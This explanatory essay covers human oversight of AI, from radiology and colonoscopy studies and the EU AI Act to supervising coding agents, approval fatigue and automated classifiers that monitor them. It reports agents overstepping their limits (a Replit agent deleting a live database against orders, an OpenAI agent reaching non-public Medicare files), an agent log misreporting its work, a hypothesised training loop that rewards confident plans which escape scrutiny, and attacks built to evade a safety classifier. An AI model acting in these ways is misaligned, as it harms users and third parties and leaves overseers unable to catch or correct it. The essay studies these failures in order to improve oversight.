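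People still follow the mistakes of newer systems, even though these systems are more accurate. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time, and even very experienced ones were right only 46 per cent of the time.

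The MASAI trial tested a different arrangement in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The trial's latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also include cancers that women developed between screenings after a clear result.

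| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a breast-screening trial, radiologists supported by a learned system found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The trial was designed to test whether cancers diagnosed between screenings would become much more common, and they did not. They were 12 per cent less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. Some of the extra cancers found may never have harmed the women, and nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

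MASAI is much stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because it was randomised and measured what happened to patients. It shows that a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can outperform existing practice. The AI system was used mainly to direct radiologists' time to the women who needed it most, whereas the older programs had only added marks to every image. However, the trial tested one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show how often radiologists caught the system's errors.

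### When the AI is switched off

A screening programme that works well with AI may still leave doctors less able to work without it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The system points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres used it for only some patients, so the researchers could compare how well 19 experienced doctors performed without it before and after its introduction.

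In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of six percentage points remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the system may become less attentive or motivated when it is off.

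The study was observational, the two groups contained different patients, and doctors may have had reasons for using the AI on some of them. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients even with the AI, which is also below the earlier rate. Unless the system made them worse while it was on, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that something else at the centres had changed. Three months is also very little time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they expected help, which might be easier to reverse.

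A 2023 analysis by Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 per cent of patients with AI and 36 per cent without it. The decline in doctors' unaided performance therefore does not make the AI harmful overall. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's misses, or to carry on when it fails, needs to measure how well they work without it. A randomised trial in which some doctors regularly practised without AI would show whether this practice prevents the decline.

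### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under Article 14, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires that organisation to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

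High-risk uses include hiring, grading exams and judging applications for credit. The duties for these uses were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

The experiments support some of these requirements better than others. Authority to overrule the system is clearly necessary. Being able to interpret its output protects much less reliably, since explanations often persuade people to accept errors. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, telling people they must check did not make them do it. The article does not specify what share of a system's errors an overseer should catch, so a provider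 can supply every feature it lists without showing that overseers catch any errors.

Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, made a broader objection in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

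The law can encourage nominal human checks. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may gain by having someone sign off on each decision. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Adding a nominal check is therefore not always enough to avoid the rules.

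There are still good reasons to keep oversight requirements. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, because technical measures cannot remove every risk. Overseers also do much that average accuracy doesn't measure. They may recognise that a case is unlike anything in the training data, or that a decision is legal but unfair, and someone refused a loan can ask them to look again. Without a requirement, some organisations would let the system decide and give nobody the power to reverse its decisions.

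Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The MASAI trial is close to a model for such evidence, because it tested radiologists and software together, under working conditions, against the existing practice. Most employers and lenders could not run a trial that large, but they could insert known errors into a sample of cases and count how many their overseers catch. This would give inspectors a way to measure the abilities listed in Article 14.

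### Oversight as a job

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They turned their conditions for noticing problems and acting on them into a template, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. This is useful to know before a system goes into service, but the exercise did not test whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

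Even a well-equipped overseer may do the work badly if it is dull or seems pointless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and to feel that they were contributing something.

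The researchers combined these requests with a theory from organisational psychology about what makes a job good. According to this theory, work should be stimulating, let people become good at it, give them some choice in how they do it, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. Their advice includes giving overseers varied tasks, feedback on their performance, and contact with colleagues and with the people their decisions affect.

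For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week from an AI assistant used by 159 statistics students, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

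After two months the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review and could discuss them with each other. Having a choice made the work more interesting, and the tutors valued the discussions. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, but only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their reviews mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could fix this as long as most comments led to no visible change.

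Eight tutors on one course cannot represent overseers in general, and the study examined how they experienced the work rather than how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Their complaint still matters in practice, because overseers whose corrections go into a queue with no feedback don't learn which ones were right, and over time they have less reason to look for more mistakes. MYCIN's experts, by contrast, could rerun a case and immediately see what their new rule had done.

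## How people oversee AI agents that act

The tutors reviewed conversations that had already ended, and an error they missed could do little more than mislead a student. An AI agent may edit files, send messages or spend money while it works, and its overseer has to judge some of these actions before they happen and others when it may be too late to undo them.

### One task from instruction to result

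Magentic-UI, an experimental system from Microsoft, has an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company try it. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

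Before the agent starts, it displays a plan that the user can edit. The plan might be to look up both sets of prices, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract. The user can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but cannot tell from the plan what the agent will find or assume while carrying it out. If toddlers get in free and the agent includes a ticket for one, the answer will be wrong even though the plan was right.

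An approval prompt shows one action just before it happens. Magentic-UI asks for approval of actions it cannot reverse, so it would interrupt this user only if she had also told it to buy the passes. The prompt would show her the purchase but not the mistake about the toddler, which happened several steps earlier, during work that needed no approval.

While the agent works, a list of its actions appears beside a live view of its browser, and the user can take over at any time. She could see the agent add a ticket for the toddler, but if it never opened the page with the rule about free admission, she wouldn't see that page. She also has to be watching, and eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, largely because it was slow.

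When the agent finishes, the user gets an answer and a summary of how the agent reached it. She will probably read the answer, since it is what she wanted, but an error in a sum of money is hard to spot just by looking at it. If the agent has already bought the passes, all she can do is ask for a refund.

Even with all these chances to intervene, participants got a wrong answer in ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task. The agent's log could also mislead them. One participant, who ordered a pizza with two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

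In a second study, the researchers tried to make the record easier to check. Twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed "reasonable", and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

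The final design listed the task's requirements alongside the assumptions the agent had made. In a third study, again with 12 people, this helped participants find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Estimates from 12 people are rough, but this combination is bad for oversight because someone confident in a wrong answer has no reason to keep checking.

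### What developers gain and what they do

People accept these gaps in what they can see because agents get more done. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding assistant with a coding agent in April and May 2025. The participants were 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions, but had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself, on the same type of programming problem.

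The students solved 25 per cent of the problems correctly with Copilot and 60 per cent with the agent. A correct solution took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, or 27.9 minutes including the agent's working time. The researchers counted the student's time only between the agent stopping and starting again, so the 12.5 minutes exclude any time a student spent supervising it while it worked.

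Just over half the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference was not statistically significant. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another said Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. These students were new to agents, and models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the size of the gain is out of date. But improving the model does not by itself ensure that users understand what it has done.

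Experienced developers have worked out routines for supervising AI agents. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 of them use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervise. Sheridan had divided the supervision of automatic machines into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park and colleagues identified seven stages from the drawings and observations: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable material such as instructions.

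Waiting is a separate stage in this scheme, and the one in which a supervisor is most likely to turn to something else. Park and colleagues also applied their scheme to discussions on Reddit, where developers described three ways to reduce the work. They put most of their effort into the plan, had other agents do some of the checking, and wrote down corrections they kept having to repeat. All three move supervision away from the moment when the agent acts.

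The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their own, which may have made the two schemes more alike. The study describes what developers do but does not measure how many errors they catch.

### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure this. The team included Pattie Maes, whose 1993 email agent learned from its user's corrections. The researchers gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, run or change it, or question the agent, before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had an error that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests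 did not guarantee correct code.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors.

| Silent errors | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 39% |
| First round of three tasks | 28% |
| Second round, after participants saw their earlier results | 51% |
| Beginners in Python | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| Task immediately after a visible failure | 50% |
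| Visible failure, then a correct task, then a silent error | 9% |

People who missed an error usually did not suspect it. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped people catch errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful on the next task, but the effect was gone once the agent had done one task well. That comparison includes only 35 tasks, so the figures could easily change in a larger study.

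Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. The team also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably distinguished people who were about to miss an error from those who would catch it, so an employer could not use these signals to tell when an overseer has stopped paying attention.

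### Approving almost everything

An approval prompt is a safeguard only if the person reads what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

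A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and approving those is correct. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they can evidently be critical. A plan is presented once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, whereas a permission prompt contains a technical command and may be the fiftieth that day.

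Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to test how well people read the prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and one permission prompt during the session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

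The testers had no project of their own to lose, so people at work may do better than 13.6 per cent. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, since the stakes did not change. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Horvitz's rule for when a program should ask its user accounts for the annoyance of an unnecessary question. If the decline is real, the rule should also account for the possibility that each question makes later answers less reliable.

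The way people oversee agents also changes with experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent continue. The Decoder reports from the same research that new users automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

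Experienced users seem to shift from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. The figures do not measure how many mistakes these users stop or miss. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom it has worked well.

### The argument that overseeing wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat fatigue as part of a larger problem in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their position paper draws on other people's research to argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to check it while it runs. This job falls to the user, who is also trying to do her own work. Plans, actions and written reasoning arrive faster than she can study them, so she takes shortcuts.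 Experienced developers, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Meanwhile the overseer does less of the underlying work, so she may lose the skill to recognise a bad result, or never acquire it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The phrase covers both lapses of attention, which can begin within an hour and pass after a break, and the loss of skill, which happens over months and which rest does not reverse.

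They also describe how training could make matters worse. Suppose an agent can present the same plan in a long version that includes its doubts or a short, confident one. Tired users approve the short version more often. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will make the agent produce short, confident plans more often. Users then have less to question and approve even faster, which strengthens the signal for the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is treated as a sign of careful checking.

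This loop is possible, but the paper does not report a deployed agent that has gone through it. One part has experimental support, because training on human feedback has made a language model better at getting people to accept its wrong answers. Whether the whole loop occurs depends on how developers use approvals. They could break it by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

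Mitchell and colleagues propose many other measures. Agents could ask users to record their own view before showing a recommendation, or group related actions for review together. Employers could limit the length of shifts, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Tracking how long each review takes might reveal fading attention, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

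### Three objections

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent needs them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and cite users' complaints and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain study is early and concerns a different task, so it is weak evidence about how people approve commands. The data from Claude Code are a better reply, because they show that many users are adapting by turning off the requests for approval.

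Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records, to solve the problem. The authors partly agree, and several of their own proposals are tools. But a tired person may not read an explanation, and explanations can persuade people of something false. An interface also can't shorten a shift or give an overseer expertise she lacks. The Magentic-UI studies support their doubts, since a carefully designed summary saved time but didn't make people more accurate.

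The most ambitious objection is that alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend, will remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that any agent could suit everyone, because users want different and sometimes conflicting things. The Magentic-UI participants changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. Mitchell and colleagues think training on people's ratings is not enough either, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. These replies show that oversight is still needed, but not that it always will be, and Licklider also expected people's share of the work to shrink.

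### What carries over from older automation

The evidence about attention applies fairly well to AI agents. Agents create much the same conditions as the experiments on monitoring reliable machines, since they usually behave well and their users want to do something else while the agents work. The testers who approved dangerous commands resemble the students who followed false instructions from a flight aid.

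The loss of skill is less certain. Bainbridge was writing about operators who had once run their plants by hand, whereas many people use agents for work they could never do themselves. The drop in doctors' results after an AI system was introduced for bowel examinations may have had other causes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding silent errors than those who rarely did. Participants improved in the second round, after seeing their earlier results. This suggests that people can get better at oversight when they receive feedback, though practice and luck may explain part of the improvement, and one session cannot reveal slow decline.

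An agent is easier to supervise than an aircraft in some ways, because a programmer can usually pause it and restore an earlier version of a file. It is harder in other ways, because an agent may behave differently after each update, while the 737's flight computer had a fixed set of modes that a pilot could eventually learn. Airlines also train their pilots and test them regularly, but nobody trains or tests a person who installs a coding agent at home.

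### Software that reviews the agent

If people review permission prompts poorly, another program can review the agent's actions instead. Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for its individual and team subscriptions.

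The case for this is strong. The classifier reviewed the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. It did no worse late in a session. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Some of its other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, but users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied attacks designed to get past the classifier.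 After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Commands written to look dangerous are probably easier to recognise than an agent's own errors of judgement. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Asking the user is most useful in these cases, because she knows best what she meant to allow. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

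Other automated reviewers choose what a person should look at. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors of coding agents. In one part, the researchers had altered software so that its meaning changed but all the existing tests still passed. For example, a program meant to count only exact answers as correct might accept similar ones. Another part used real sessions in which a user had later objected to a decision the agent made, and the monitor had to identify that decision from what came before the objection.

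The monitors did better in most settings when a separate program first organised the evidence into a map of what the agent had done and why it mattered to the task. This approach suits the silent errors that people miss, because it directs people to a particular decision and the evidence for it. However, the benchmark scores the monitors and does not measure whether people who receive their warnings make better decisions.

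### An invented example of the workload

In a hypothetical example of how a filter can help a reviewer, an organisation's agents make 1,000 requests for permission, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request needs 16.7 hours and, because she gets tired, catches only 3 of the 10 harmful ones.

Now an automated filter approves 900 requests and sends her the other 100, which include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. She is fresher and catches 90 per cent of those, so she stops about 7 in 100 minutes, more than twice as many as before in a tenth of the time. But the filter approves the other 2 without her seeing them.

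The organisation could block all 100 requests without asking anyone. This would stop the 8 harmful requests, but also the 92 harmless ones. The reviewer mainly helps by letting those 92 through, though she also misses about one harmful request.

A filter gives the reviewer time to pay attention, but the result also depends on her using that time to catch 90 per cent. If she caught only 17 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, she would stop one or two of the 8, fewer than the tired reviewer in the first arrangement.

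Finding out what the filter misses takes separate work. A random sample of 100 of the 900 approved requests would have only about a 21 per cent chance of including at least one of the 2 harmful ones. Someone could measure the filter's miss rate much faster by planting known harmful requests, but only for the kinds of harm they thought to plant.

### Harm that comes to light later

An approval prompt also protects only what the person answering it can see. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure in how people and agents interact. All 12 occurred whether the user took part in each step or had handed over most of the task. Greater autonomy changed how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it.

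In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database while he had forbidden changes, and he learned of it only afterwards. The same year, an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent and were not asked to approve its actions.

Such databases depend on what journalists and others report, so they probably contain too many dramatic failures and too few that someone quietly corrected. Researchers therefore cannot use them to estimate how often agents fail, but the recorded cases do show that the ability to notice, stop or reverse a mistake depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model.

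A mistake can also go unnoticed for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government did not hear until September. Wiener worried about this kind of situation, in which a machine's owner can stop it but does not know that he should.

A more attentive person approving the agent's actions would have helped only if the agent had been set to ask before it opened the files. To shorten the delay, a person or program has to search the records of agents' actions soon after they happen, and the operator has to tell the people affected without waiting another month. The government was responsible for the files, but for about three months it could not investigate the access or warn anyone about it.
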